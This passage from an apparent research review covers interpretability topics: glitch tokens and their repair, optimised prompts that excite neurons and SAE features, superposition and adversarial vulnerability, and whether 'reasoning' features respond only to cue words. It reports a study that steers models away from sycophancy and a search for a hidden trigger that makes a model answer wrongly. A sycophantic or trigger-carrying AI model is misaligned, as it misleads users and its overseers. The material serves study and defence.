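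Across ten models, the gradient search found an average of 612 glitch tokens in the first 1,000 it tested. Land and Bartolo's indicators found 554 with the same number of tests. The gradient search was better on most models, but on Llama 3.1 8B the indicators were ahead after 1,000 tests (664 to 568) and behind after 2,000. The search worked nearly as well from random starting points as from the token with the shortest embedding.

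### Repair by spelling the token differently

Newer models have the problem too. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, and counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length. By this even broader definition, an average of 14.88% of a model's vocabulary were glitch tokens. The evidence for closed models is thinner. Tang and colleagues cite a user's bug report about GPT-6 and a forum post about Claude Opus 5.

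One example is "fortawesome", a name connected with an icon library. Given this string as a single glitch token, the model described a game about building forts. When a space was added to the name, the tokeniser split it into normal tokens and the model described the icon library. The model therefore had knowledge of the library but could not access it through the single token.

Deleting the merge rule that creates a glitch token leaves the token split into its parts, but can also break normal tokens. On Llama 3.1 8B, this method repaired 36.82% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.73% of the normal ones, and the overall share of glitch tokens rose from 17.17% to 18.91%. Normal tokens broke because longer tokens are built from shorter ones. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also prevented the tokeniser from forming "Infrastructure", a normal token.

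GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens after the text has been encoded, without changing the tokeniser or the model's weights or activations. For each glitch token, it lists sequences of normal tokens that spell exactly the same bytes, ranks them by how often their parts and neighbouring pairs fail in short tests, and tries the best eight in full prompts. It adds a replacement to a lookup table only if the replacement also passes a separate set of prompts. When the model is in use, the system uses this table to swap the tokens.

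This method repaired 85.10% of the glitch tokens on average and reduced their share of the vocabulary to 2.27%. The best method that intervenes inside the model repaired 70.73%, and GlitchProber's own repair, which adjusts activations, repaired 24.63%. No normal token got worse, because the table contains only glitch tokens. The choice of replacement matters a great deal, since cutting every glitch token by a fixed rule, for example into single characters, repaired at most 54% on the three models where Tang and colleagues tried it.

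In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens have no alternative spelling in normal tokens. After any change to the weights, developers also have to rebuild the table, which took 20 minutes to about two hours on eight graphics cards. On practical tasks with glitch tokens in the input, such as copying text and completing code identifiers, accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, so about a third of the answers were still wrong.

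The repair spells the same text with different tokens, so an obscure meaning cannot explain the failures that this change fixes.

### One string, many token sequences

GlitchPatch relies on there being more than one way to split a string into tokens. For example, " cat" may be a single token, or " " and "cat", or " c" and "at". If every piece were in the vocabulary, a string of n characters could be split in 2^(n−1) ways, which is 8 for " cat" and over half a million for 20 characters. For a given string, the tokeniser always produces the same split, called the canonical tokenisation, and a model normally sees no other during training.

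In the NeurIPS paper *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, with the text of the questions split at random into smaller pieces than usual or into single characters. The table shows the average share of its normal performance that each model retained.

| Model | Random cuts | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
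| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These averages somewhat overstate the models' performance, because more than half of the benchmarks are multiple choice, where guessing also earns points. On one set of easy science questions, most with four options, OLMo's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 36.4% with single-character tokens, but Qwen's fell by only 3.6 points. Models evidently learn a good deal about how their tokens are spelled.

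Models do better on some tasks when text is split in a non-canonical way. Llama 3.1 8B normally receives 1000000 as "100", "000", "0", because its tokeniser groups digits from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do, accuracy on adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting words into characters raised letter-counting accuracy from 66.5% to 73.5%. The same effect may have inflated the repair figures above, because two of the three tests in GlitchPatch are about spelling and length, which may become easier for any token once it is split. The effect can't be large, however, because the repair rate was still 82.24% when Tang and colleagues counted only tokens that failed the repetition test.

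A model that can handle a word split into unusual tokens does not process it as the same text as the usual split. Zheng and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B a misspelled word and a correctly spelled word split into unusual tokens, and asked which was misspelled. The instruction-tuned version was right 55.8% of the time and the base model 48.2%, which is about chance. Both could repeat the intended word in over 90% of cases. The models seem to recognise the word but treat it as a typing error.

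This would also explain why base models, which have had no instruction tuning, produce nonsense after such input. A base model continues a text in its existing style, including any errors, and one answered a recipe request with "I aam glade tio hear". An instruction-tuned model has learned to answer fluently whatever the question looks like. In a small training experiment, this robustness appeared only when a template separated the instruction from the response.

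A learned score can therefore depend on how the text is split into tokens, which a reader cannot see. A search that picks vocabulary entries one at a time can end on a sequence that the tokeniser would never produce from the same text. Anyone who copies the string into a prompt then gives the model different tokens, so retokenising the string and scoring it again is a useful test of a high score. The search can also choose entries that no text produces. Land and Bartolo found over 1,400 emoji tokens of this kind in Cohere's Command R models, all of them untrained.

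### Whether optimised prompts depend on under-trained tokens

Under-trained tokens cause abnormal activations and outputs, but Rumbelow and Watkins found them at the centres of embedding clusters, not in their optimised prompts. Their discovery is therefore not evidence that optimised prompts score highly because they contain such tokens, though the circumstances of the discovery may have encouraged that idea.

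The most direct evidence comes from GlitchMiner, whose gradient search found glitch tokens. However, it scored tokens by the model's uncertainty when repeating them, which is close to the definition of a glitch token. A search that maximises a reward or a feature's activation has no such built-in link to glitch tokens. Land and Bartolo mention that several under-trained tokens in Llama 2 had turned up in earlier work on steering the model's output, which shows that searches sometimes select these tokens but not how much they contribute. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) reports that optimised prompts use rarer tokens than natural ones, and suggests that under-trained tokens may give a stronger signal during the search.

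The token-swap calculation only partly supports that suggestion. If weight decay has shrunk E_v to nearly zero, the estimated gain (E_v − E_current)·∇f is approximately −E_current·∇f, which is the same for every such token. In the earlier two-dimensional example, this is 0, while the better of the two candidates has a gain of 0.9. A near-zero embedding is therefore unlikely to rank first when the vocabulary contains tokens whose embeddings point along ∇f. Its true effect may still be large if the search tries it, because normalisation layers can scale a very short vector up to the usual length. The calculation doesn't apply to tokens that kept a random starting value or occurred a few times in training, and these could rank anywhere.

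Other results suggest that optimised prompts can work without under-trained tokens. The triggers for the inference classifiers were mostly ordinary words such as "nobody", and those for the contract classifier became only slightly weaker when the search had to avoid word fragments. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) tested prompts optimised to reproduce the effect of a natural prompt, and found that replacing a single token generally changed the model's output more than in natural prompts. This sensitivity was spread over nearly all the tokens, which is hard to reconcile with one or two glitch tokens producing most of a prompt's effect.

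A direct test would run the same search twice, once with the full vocabulary and once without the tokens that Land and Bartolo's method confirms as under-trained, and compare the highest scores. The detection studies did not include this comparison because their subject was the tokens themselves. Until someone runs it, a rare token in an optimised prompt is a reason to check for an artifact but does not explain the score.

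## Prompts built to excite one neuron or SAE feature

Researchers also search for strings that excite a single unit inside a language model, such as a neuron or an SAE feature, to learn what the unit responds to. The more common method is to run the model on a large text collection and read the passages that activate the unit most. This can mislead when two properties occur together. If every passage about opera in the collection is in Italian, a reader cannot tell whether the unit responds to opera or to Italian, but a search can build a text that has only one of the two. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) gives this as a reason for building inputs, and adds that the collections are usually smaller than the model's training data. However, a search can also excite a unit with tokens that no writer would combine, and it is then unclear whether the result reflects the unit's normal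 role.

### The price of fluency

Thompson and colleagues designed Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), a search with a fluency penalty, for this purpose. It maximises

L_λ(t) = f(t) − λ · C(t)

where f(t) is the unit's activation on the prompt t and C(t) is the prompt's mean cross-entropy. To get C(t), one runs a language model over the prompt and averages −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token before reading it. Predictable text has a low C(t). The exponential of C(t) is the perplexity. Twelve-token passages from the Pile, the text collection used in these experiments, have an average cross-entropy of 3.7, which is a perplexity of about 40. Thompson and colleagues treat anything below 6, a perplexity of about 400, as within the normal range.

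The weight λ sets how much activation the search will trade for a one-unit drop in cross-entropy. The best value depends on the neuron and on how readable the prompt must be, so EPO keeps a population of eight prompts, one for each of eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10. In every round it makes variants of all the prompts by swapping tokens and pools them. For each λ, it then keeps the candidate with the highest L_λ, which may come from a prompt previously kept for a different λ. The result is a trade-off curve, a set of prompts for which the search found no alternative that was more fluent and also had higher activation.

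The table shows four points on the curve for neuron 0 in layer 2 of Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. The last three columns are calculated from the published values using the formula.

| Prompt | Activation | Perplexity | L at λ = 0.1 | L at λ = 1 | L at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRC) and other discoursing members held a meeting | −0.05 | 42 | −0.42 | −3.80 | −37.5 |
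| HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap | 2.59 | 82 | 2.15 | −1.81 | −41.4 |
| HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In | 4.71 | 549 | 4.08 | −1.60 | −58.4 |
| OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent | 6.71 | 156,520 | 5.51 | −5.25 | −112.9 |

At λ = 10 the most fluent prompt scores best, although it doesn't excite the neuron at all, and at λ = 0.1 the gibberish scores best. The last prompt has 2.6 times the activation of the second and about 1,900 times the perplexity. Neither of these two strings makes it clear what the neuron responds to, so a fluency penalty does not by itself make the result informative.

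Like other token-swap searches, EPO can stop too early, so it restarts every 30 rounds. Each time, it draws a random λ between 0.667 and 6 and keeps only the population's best prompt for that λ. The curve gets worse at first, but within ten rounds it is usually better at every point than before the restart.

Restarts only partly solve the problem. Over 60 runs on another neuron, the best activation from a prompt with a cross-entropy below 5 ranged from 0 to 8.6, depending on the random starting text. Cardoso and colleagues instead start from several groups of prompts, which they build by adding likely tokens. They keep the groups from competing so that an early success in one does not displace the others. Their method consistently reached higher activations than EPO on SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

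### The "example" neuron

Those 60 runs were on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, which responds to phrases that introduce an example. The table shows the relevant part of some prompts that Thompson and colleagues found.

| Key phrase | Text before it | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| so for example | readable | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| (ie example, if | readable | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| (For exampl, | partly readable | 6.85 | 8.06 |
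| for EX'd example | partly readable | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| example f.ie. | partly readable | 8.02 | 7.43 |
| (so for example | scrambled | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| example, | scrambled | 8.16 | 10.16 |

The neuron also responds to "exmaple" and to the Spanish "ejemplo". The tokens differ but the meaning is the same, so at high activations the neuron seems to track the meaning fairly well. The search has an advantage here because a text collection would have to be very large to contain many such misspellings.

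Strings like "example f.ie." combine several cues with roughly the same meaning. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so if "example" and "i.e." both contribute, a text with both can score higher than a text with only one. Writers rarely use two such phrases in a row because the second adds nothing for a reader. Thompson and colleagues compared the search results with the 64 most activating passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the search found strings with activations 1 to 1.5 higher than any of the passages.

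However, the table suggests that stacking is only part of the reason. "Example f.ie." scored barely higher than the readable sentence ending in "so for example". The two highest scores came from ordinary phrases that followed scrambled text, such as "Thedate*KKril%)". Something in the scrambled text must have raised the activation, and it was apparently not another cue for an example.

The label "example neuron" also fits only the neuron's highest activations. Below an activation of 5, many unrelated prompts excite the neuron, and Thompson and colleagues warn that the strongest prompts may not represent what a unit usually does. For some neurons, even the strongest prompts have no common theme. The prompts for neuron 1000 in layer 3 contained words like "nodal" and "modules", list numbers such as "1:", and the word "depending". They excited the neuron more than anything in the text collection,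 where the highest activation was 4.6, but didn't make its function any clearer.

### Random directions can be excited too

Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO on random directions in Pythia-12B's residual stream, the vector of 5,120 values that passes from layer to layer, with each layer adding its output. They drew 50 directions in each of seven layers and, for each direction, searched for text whose activations point along it as strongly as possible.

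Some directions are easier to excite than others, so they put the results on a common scale. They measured the alignment a of 1,024 random token sequences with each direction and used its mean μ and standard deviation σ to convert every later result:

z = (a − μ) / σ

EPO reached higher values of z than a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan did slightly better, though the two distributions were broadly similar. EPO's advantage on these directions therefore came from unusual text with a cross-entropy of 6 or more.

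To show how efficient the search is, Thompson and colleagues estimate that random sampling would need about a trillion draws to get a result 7.5 standard deviations above the mean. In a Gaussian distribution, the probability of such a result is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so it would take about thirty trillion draws on average. A trillion draws corresponds to about seven standard deviations. The larger number strengthens their point, but it depends on the alignments staying Gaussian far beyond the range that 1,024 samples can confirm.

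A random direction has no intended meaning. If a search can push activations this far along one, an extreme value is not evidence that a direction represents a concept or that the string contains that concept.

### How unrelated features add up

Superposition may explain how a string can excite a feature without containing what the feature represents. A network is in superposition when it represents more features than its activations have dimensions. In a space of d dimensions, at most d directions can be perpendicular to each other, so the remaining features have to share directions to some extent. Suppose feature i has a direction v_i of length 1 and an activation a_i. Projecting the activation vector h onto the direction of feature j then gives

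v_j·h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j·v_i), summed over all other features i

The first term is the feature's own activation, and the sum is interference from features that overlap with it. If feature j is absent from the text, a_j is 0, but three unrelated features, each with an activation of 4 and an overlap of 0.3, still produce a reading of 3 × 4 × 0.3 = 3.6.

In ordinary text this rarely causes trouble. Gorton and Lewis (2025) explain in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that few features are active at once, and that networks can learn a threshold that removes small readings. With a threshold of 1.5, one of the three features alone would contribute 1.2 and have no effect, but all three together would exceed the threshold by 2.1. A search selects for such combinations and can add them to real content. A string with the target feature at 4 and the three others as well gives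 7.6, more than the target feature produces alone. This could be why the highest scores for the "example" neuron came from an ordinary phrase after scrambled text, though Thompson and colleagues did not trace the source of the extra activation.

Experiments on small networks support the mechanism. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that vulnerability to adversarial inputs more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Conversely, Gorton and Lewis showed that training toy networks on adversarial inputs made them more robust and reduced superposition.

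In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested whether overlaps between features predict which attacks work. They trained small classifiers that had to represent their classes in fewer dimensions than classes, then used the class directions to calculate which change to the input should do the most damage. Attacks found by gradient search pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated change, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with about 0 for random changes. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

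The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between models. Features that often occur together limit how a network can arrange its directions. Without such correlations in the training data, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations linked all the classes, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

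The evidence is weaker in image classifiers. With ten classes in two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted well how an attack would affect the other classes (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Accuracy under attack hardly changed, from 11.5% with two dimensions to 13.8% with ten. Overlap between class directions shaped the attacks, but removing most of it did not make the classifiers robust. Overlap in earlier layers may be responsible, or there may be another cause. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. They also worked with continuous changes to numerical inputs, so it remains an inference that token searches on language models exploit the same interference.

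### ContextBench

Thompson and colleagues studied a handful of neurons. To compare search methods on many units, Graham and colleagues built ContextBench, choosing 205 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. The features differ in how often they are active, how many different words excite them, and whether they respond to a single token or a whole passage. The published win rates match those for the 102 Gemma features alone.

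For each feature, Graham and colleagues compared the highest activation that each method reached at a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Their comparisons included the passages from a text collection that activated the feature most, and prompts that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote after receiving those passages and a published description of the feature.

| Search method | Beat the passages | Beat GPT-4o |
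|---|---|---|
| Token swaps without a fluency penalty | 68.8% | 82.1% |
| EPO | 95.1% | 97.3% |
| EPO with rewriting by GPT-4o | 94.9% | 98.7% |
| EPO with inpainting | 96.9% | 98.6% |

The last two methods are new variants of EPO. In the first, GPT-4o writes fluent versions of the current candidates every 50 rounds, and the search continues from them. In the second, a model that fills gaps in text replaces most of the prompt every 15 rounds but leaves the most activating tokens in place. Both variants change several tokens at once, so they can reach strings that a series of single swaps would miss. Most strings from the search without a fluency penalty fell outside the permitted range. Even counting those, that search had an average activation of only 2.18, compared with 3.33 for EPO, on a scale where 1 is the highest activation in the text collection.

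These win rates are high partly because the range of cross-entropy is wide. Its upper limit of 9 is a perplexity of about 8,100, while Thompson and colleagues had put the edge of normal text at about 400. The two limits are not strictly comparable, since the models and prompt lengths differ. Graham and colleagues also had five people rate the fluency of 80 sentences, and the ratings agreed closely with the cross-entropy (a rank correlation of 0.94). This shows that cross-entropy ranks texts well by fluency, but not that a text near the upper limit is readable.

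The choice of target matters even more. The win rates in the table are for the highest activation on any single token. When Graham and colleagues optimised the average activation over all tokens instead, EPO beat the passages on only 67.3% of features, and the inpainting variant did so on 50.0%. The search is much better at producing high activation on one token than throughout a text.

### Wrong labels and unintended solutions

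For some features, the search was more informative than the description published on Neuronpedia, an online catalogue in which a language model labels each feature from its most activating passages. One feature mostly responds to the number "1", but its label was misleading. GPT-4o followed the label and wrote prompts that hardly excited the feature, while the EPO variants found inputs that excited it. For another feature, the passages suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but the search got higher activations with famous people from the past.

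This finding is compatible with the warning that the strongest prompts misrepresent a unit's normal function, because the two concern different questions. One strong activation without the labelled property is enough to cast doubt on a label, but not to establish a new one, because the activation could come from interference. The digit "1" is a convincing correction because it occurs in ordinary text, where anyone can check whether it excites the feature. "Thedate*KKril%)" leads to no such prediction. The highest-scoring prompt is therefore often the least useful result, since the search is most useful as a source of hypotheses about ordinary text.

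A search can also raise its score in a way that misses the point of the task, as EPO did with "shingles" in the story about a healthcare plan. Graham and colleagues inspected 20 stories for such solutions and found that the "shingles" one was not typical. EPO exploited a double meaning in one story and reversed a sentence's implication with a conjunction in another. In eight stories it just inserted the target word, which a filter can prevent.

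The success of the search for the audit trigger also depended on the choice of target, and its prompts came close to the real ones only when it followed a supervised probe. When EPO aimed directly for wrong answers, its prompts were so unlike the real triggers that GPT-4o could pick them out from among three real ones every time. In related tests, the search got wrong answers in other ways, such as adding a second question to confuse the model, or a phrase about Japanese women and strength that had no evident connection with the trigger. A wrong answer can have many causes, whereas the probe had learned from examples what distinguishes audit prompts from others. Training such a probe requires examples of the trigger, which someone looking for an unknown trigger does not have.

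### Searching along persona directions

Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, also start from labelled examples, but use the search to change a model's behaviour. One of their targets is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion even when it is wrong. They average the activations for sycophantic examples and for non-sycophantic ones, and take the difference as the sycophancy direction v. A second version builds v from the 20 SAE features whose activations differ most between the two groups. EPO then looks for eight-token prompts that maximise

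f(t) = −(h·v) / |h|

where h is the activation vector at the last token and |h| is its length. The minus sign makes the search move away from sycophancy. The search scores each prompt together with a changing set of questions, so that the result works on more than one question.

The table shows how often three models preferred the sycophantic one of two answers.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
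|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 72.5% | 86.0% | 82.0% |
| Handwritten instruction | 70.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Search, difference of averages | 49.9% | 50.6% | 62.7% |
| Search, SAE features | 49.8% | 50.0% | 70.7% |
| Search, random direction | 74.1% | 84.6% | 81.5% |

The last row is a control that uses a random direction. Thompson and colleagues showed that a search can find prompts that excite such a direction, but here those prompts barely changed the models' sycophancy. The sycophancy direction must therefore carry information about the behaviour, or at least about the test.

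It remains uncertain which of the two it is. Saini and colleagues interpret 50% as complete neutrality, but a model that chose at random would also score 50%. The sycophantic answer was often labelled "A", and some of the optimised prompts contained the letter "b". Saini and colleagues suggest that the model copies the letter from the prompt, which would improve its score without changing how it weighs the user's opinion. Some prompts from the SAE version had broader effects, making "Yes" and "Agree" less likely and "However" and "But" more likely, which is closer to what one would expect from a less sycophantic model.

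The strongest prompts were often incoherent. One that reduced sycophancy in Llama was "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,". Optimised prompts also did not always beat handwritten instructions. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen chose a false answer 34.8% of the time with a handwritten instruction and about 41% of the time with either kind of optimised prompt.

The search produced more readable prompts when it started from an instruction instead of random tokens. With "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully." the error rate was 71.2%. The search changed this to "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", and the rate fell to 51.7%. The advice is nearly the same in both versions, so most of the improvement probably comes from the wording.

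## "Reasoning" features that respond to a few words

Saini and colleagues found their sycophancy direction by contrasting two sets of examples. Several groups have used similar contrasts to look for SAE features that represent reasoning, and have reported finding some. Their examples of reasoning are usually chains of thought, the step-by-step working that a language model writes before its answer. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features respond to the reasoning or to the words that go with it.

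### How a contrast picks features

Ma and colleagues took 1,000 texts from each of two collections of chains of thought, one on hard mathematics problems and one on general questions. As text without reasoning, they took 1,000 passages from the Pile. No text was longer than 64 tokens. For each SAE feature, they recorded the highest activation in each text and calculated Cohen's d, a standard measure of the gap between two groups:

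d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on Pile texts) / s

Here, s is the typical spread within the groups. If the means are 12 and 8 and s is 5, d is 0.8, which by convention counts as a large effect. The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates.

In the main experiments, the candidates' average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04. Calling this separation "large" overstates it. In one run with an average d of 0.83, a random reasoning text activated a candidate more strongly than a random Pile passage did in only 67% of pairs.

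Chains of thought contain "Wait", "Let" and "So" much more often than other text, so a feature that responds only to "Wait" gets a high d. This resembles the annotation artifacts in SNLI, but an SAE trains without labels, so it has not learned a wrong label. Researchers introduce the error when they name a feature after the group of texts in which it is most active.

The candidate features also depended on the collection used to find them. In six layers of two Gemma 3 models, the top 100 for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions shared only 11 to 32 features. Features that represent reasoning in general should rank highly in both.

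### Why a sparse code keeps the cue

A cue such as "Wait" moves the activations in the same direction every time, so an SAE can capture it with one feature. The content of the reasoning differs from text to text. If that content is spread over many directions, each contributes little, and the SAE's penalty for active features removes small contributions first.

Ma and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem about a simplified activation vector:

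h = a·v₁ + b·g

The cue has direction v₁ and strength a. The vector g represents the varied content. It is random, spreads evenly over k − 1 further directions v₂ to v_k, and has an average squared length of 1, so b is the content's overall strength. All k directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The SAE picks the activations z₁ to z_k that minimise

|h − Σ z_i v_i|² + λ Σ |z_i|

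The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty of λ per unit of activation. Because the directions are perpendicular, each z_i can be solved for separately. It equals the component of h along v_i, moved towards zero by λ/2, or zero if the component is smaller than λ/2.

The cue therefore loses λ/2, however large k is. The typical size of the content along any one direction is b/√(k − 1), which shrinks as k grows, so more and more of the content falls below the threshold. The share of its squared length that survives is on average at most

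Ψ(u) = √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

where u is the threshold λ/2 divided by the content's typical size along one direction. The table works this out for λ/b = 0.2. The exact shares come from a formula in the proof, and the last column assumes a cue as strong as the content (a = b).

| Dimensions of content (k − 1) | u | Content that survives, upper bound | Content that survives, exact | Cue that survives |
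|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 48% | 15% | 81% |
| 900 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% | 81% |

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the K largest activations. With K = 10 and 900 dimensions of content, at most 19% of the content survives.

The theorem assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If every change of plan moved the activations in one direction, that direction would behave like v₁ and the SAE would keep it. The theorem explains how a cue could displace the reasoning, but whether reasoning actually lacks a stable direction is an empirical question. Real SAEs also learn their directions, which overlap, and Ma and colleagues say their analysis does not fully describe this training.

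### Three tokens in unrelated text

To test the candidates, Ma and colleagues put cue words into text without reasoning. For each feature, they ranked the tokens in the reasoning texts by the feature's average activation on each. They added three of the top ten to a 64-token Pile passage, at the start, at intervals or in place of other words. Other variants inserted two- or three-word sequences, or inserted the cue with the words that usually come before it. They compared 500 passages with insertions to 500 without, again using Cohen's d.

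Ma and colleagues classified each feature by the variant with the largest effect. They call a feature token-driven if d is at least 0.8, partially token-driven from 0.5, weakly token-driven from 0.2, and context-dependent below that. The table shows the percentage of candidates with a large effect (at least 0.8) and with any effect (at least 0.2).

| Model and layer | Mathematics: large | Mathematics: any | General questions: large | General questions: any |
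|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 17 | 54 | 79 | 47 | 83 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 22 | 23 | 45 | 33 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B, 27 | 38 | 75 | 29 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 17 | 58 | 90 | 46 | 79 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 22 | 63 | 90 | 47 | 78 |
| Gemma 3 4B, 27 | 66 | 89 | 39 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 19 | 46 | 77 | 25 | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 | 37 | 83 | 26 | 67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 21 | 8 | 46 | 6 | 43 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 13 | 2 | 56 | 1 | 43 |

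These are 20 of the study's 22 configurations. The other two repeat the test on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with different ways of ranking the candidates, and in those 95% and 96% of the features responded. The published range of 45% to 90% covers only the first seven rows. The range over all 22 configurations is 43% to 96%.

Chance can't explain these effects. With 500 passages on each side, the standard error of d is about 0.06, so even the lowest threshold, 0.2, is three standard errors from zero. But a d of 0.2 is a small shift, and most of the affected features in the Gemma 2 models are in the weakest class. The evidence that a few words drive the candidate features is therefore strong for Gemma 3 and much weaker for Gemma 2.

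The average activations also need careful interpretation, because a few very active features dominate them. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, on mathematics, inserting the three tokens raised the average from 417 to 550, close to the 558 that real reasoning texts produced. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning texts, so for a typical feature the insertions reproduced only about a third of the difference.

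Any three stray words disrupt a passage, but Ma and colleagues report no control with randomly chosen tokens to show how much of the rise in activation comes from disruption alone. In the one configuration with published details, adding the tokens at the start was the most effective variant for about 70% of features.

The injection test also covers only half of the earlier definition of a score without meaning. It shows that activation can rise when there is no reasoning, but not that activation falls when the reasoning stays and the wording changes. Ma and colleagues tested the second half only on the context-dependent features, so a token-driven feature might respond both to "Wait" and to a change of plan expressed without that word.

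### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, to write counterexamples for the features that the inserted tokens hardly affected, testing up to 20 features per configuration. In each round, Gemini received the feature's top tokens and some strongly activating texts, and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote five texts with the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of activating texts that kept the reasoning and avoided the pattern.

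A text without reasoning succeeded if it activated the feature at more than half of its maximum on the reasoning texts. A paraphrase succeeded if it kept the activation below 5% of that maximum. The procedure ended after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds, and Gemini then classified the feature.

One feature in Gemma 3 4B responded to "I" in the phrase "First, I need to". It was equally active in a solution that adds up a girl's marbles and in a text with the same opening about wiping crumbs off a table. It was barely active in a paraphrase of the solution that began "Start by noting the 7 marbles". Other features responded to formal vocabulary such as "categorize" and "thoroughly", or to nouns common in school problems, such as "eggs" and "birds".

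Gemini examined 248 features from the 14 main configurations and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. It rated its confidence as high for 236 of those classifications. It also classified none of the 126 features from the other eight configurations as genuine reasoning features.

The marble example is convincing because the sum stays the same while the activation disappears. Other examples are weaker. Ma and colleagues count deliberate planning as reasoning, yet one supposed non-reasoning text describes someone working out which board belongs at the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they should keep, including one that only states, in a single sentence, that context helps AI systems interpret ambiguous queries. Gemini both wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdicts, so a broad or narrow definition of reasoning would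 affect both.

The procedure also looks for failures but does not measure how often they occur. Three unusual texts of each kind are enough to count against a feature that might work well on ordinary text. Since none of the 374 features passed, the results do not show how good a feature must be to pass.

### Steering the candidates

In a small steering experiment, Ma and colleagues also added a feature's direction to the activations of Gemma 3 12B while it solved problems from AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems in its 2024 edition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They used the three features with the highest d in layer 22, each at a strength of twice its maximum activation.

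| Feature | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| none | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

They summarise the outcome as "minimal changes or degradations in accuracy", but accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. An accuracy below that suggests that the intervention was strong enough to disrupt the model's answers in general. If so, we can learn little from it about the feature's normal role.

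Other groups have improved performance by steering. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) report that amplifying their reasoning features raised scores on reasoning benchmarks by 2.2% and made the chains of thought 20.5% longer. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) selects features that make the keywords of a reasoning strategy more likely, then ranks them by how well they control the model's strategy. Steering with these features redirected models from wrong approaches to correct ones and raised accuracy by 7 percentage points.

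These gains don't establish what the features represent, because a cue word can itself improve performance. Ma and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Muennighoff and colleagues raised accuracy on competition mathematics by replacing the token that ends a chain of thought with "wait". A feature that only makes "wait" more likely could have the same effect. Ma and colleagues therefore treat steering as supplementary evidence for or against a feature representing reasoning.

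### Whether cue words are part of reasoning

The disagreement is partly about what "reasoning feature" should mean. Ma and colleagues require a feature to respond to reasoning in many domains, not to respond to reasoning phrases in text that contains no reasoning, and to respond consistently when text is paraphrased. They call this definition intentionally strict. It suits researchers who want to use the feature as a measurement, such as of whether a model is changing its plan.

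A looser definition would include any feature that helps to produce reasoning. Each token a language model writes influences the ones that follow. If writing "Wait" leads the model to check its last step, then a feature that triggers the word contributes to the reasoning, even though it contains no information about the step. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) investigates this possibility by finding features that make "wait" more or less likely and steering them to see how the reasoning changes. Ma and colleagues accept that wording can be a genuine part of how reasoning is expressed, but they object to inferring from such an effect that the feature represents the underlying process.

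Galichin and colleagues chose features that were active on words associated with reasoning, so they would expect those words to activate the features. They claim that the words mark real moments of reasoning inside the model, and as evidence they report that the features exist only in models with reasoning capabilities. But one would expect the same result if the features responded to wording, since models trained to reason write "wait" and similar words more often.

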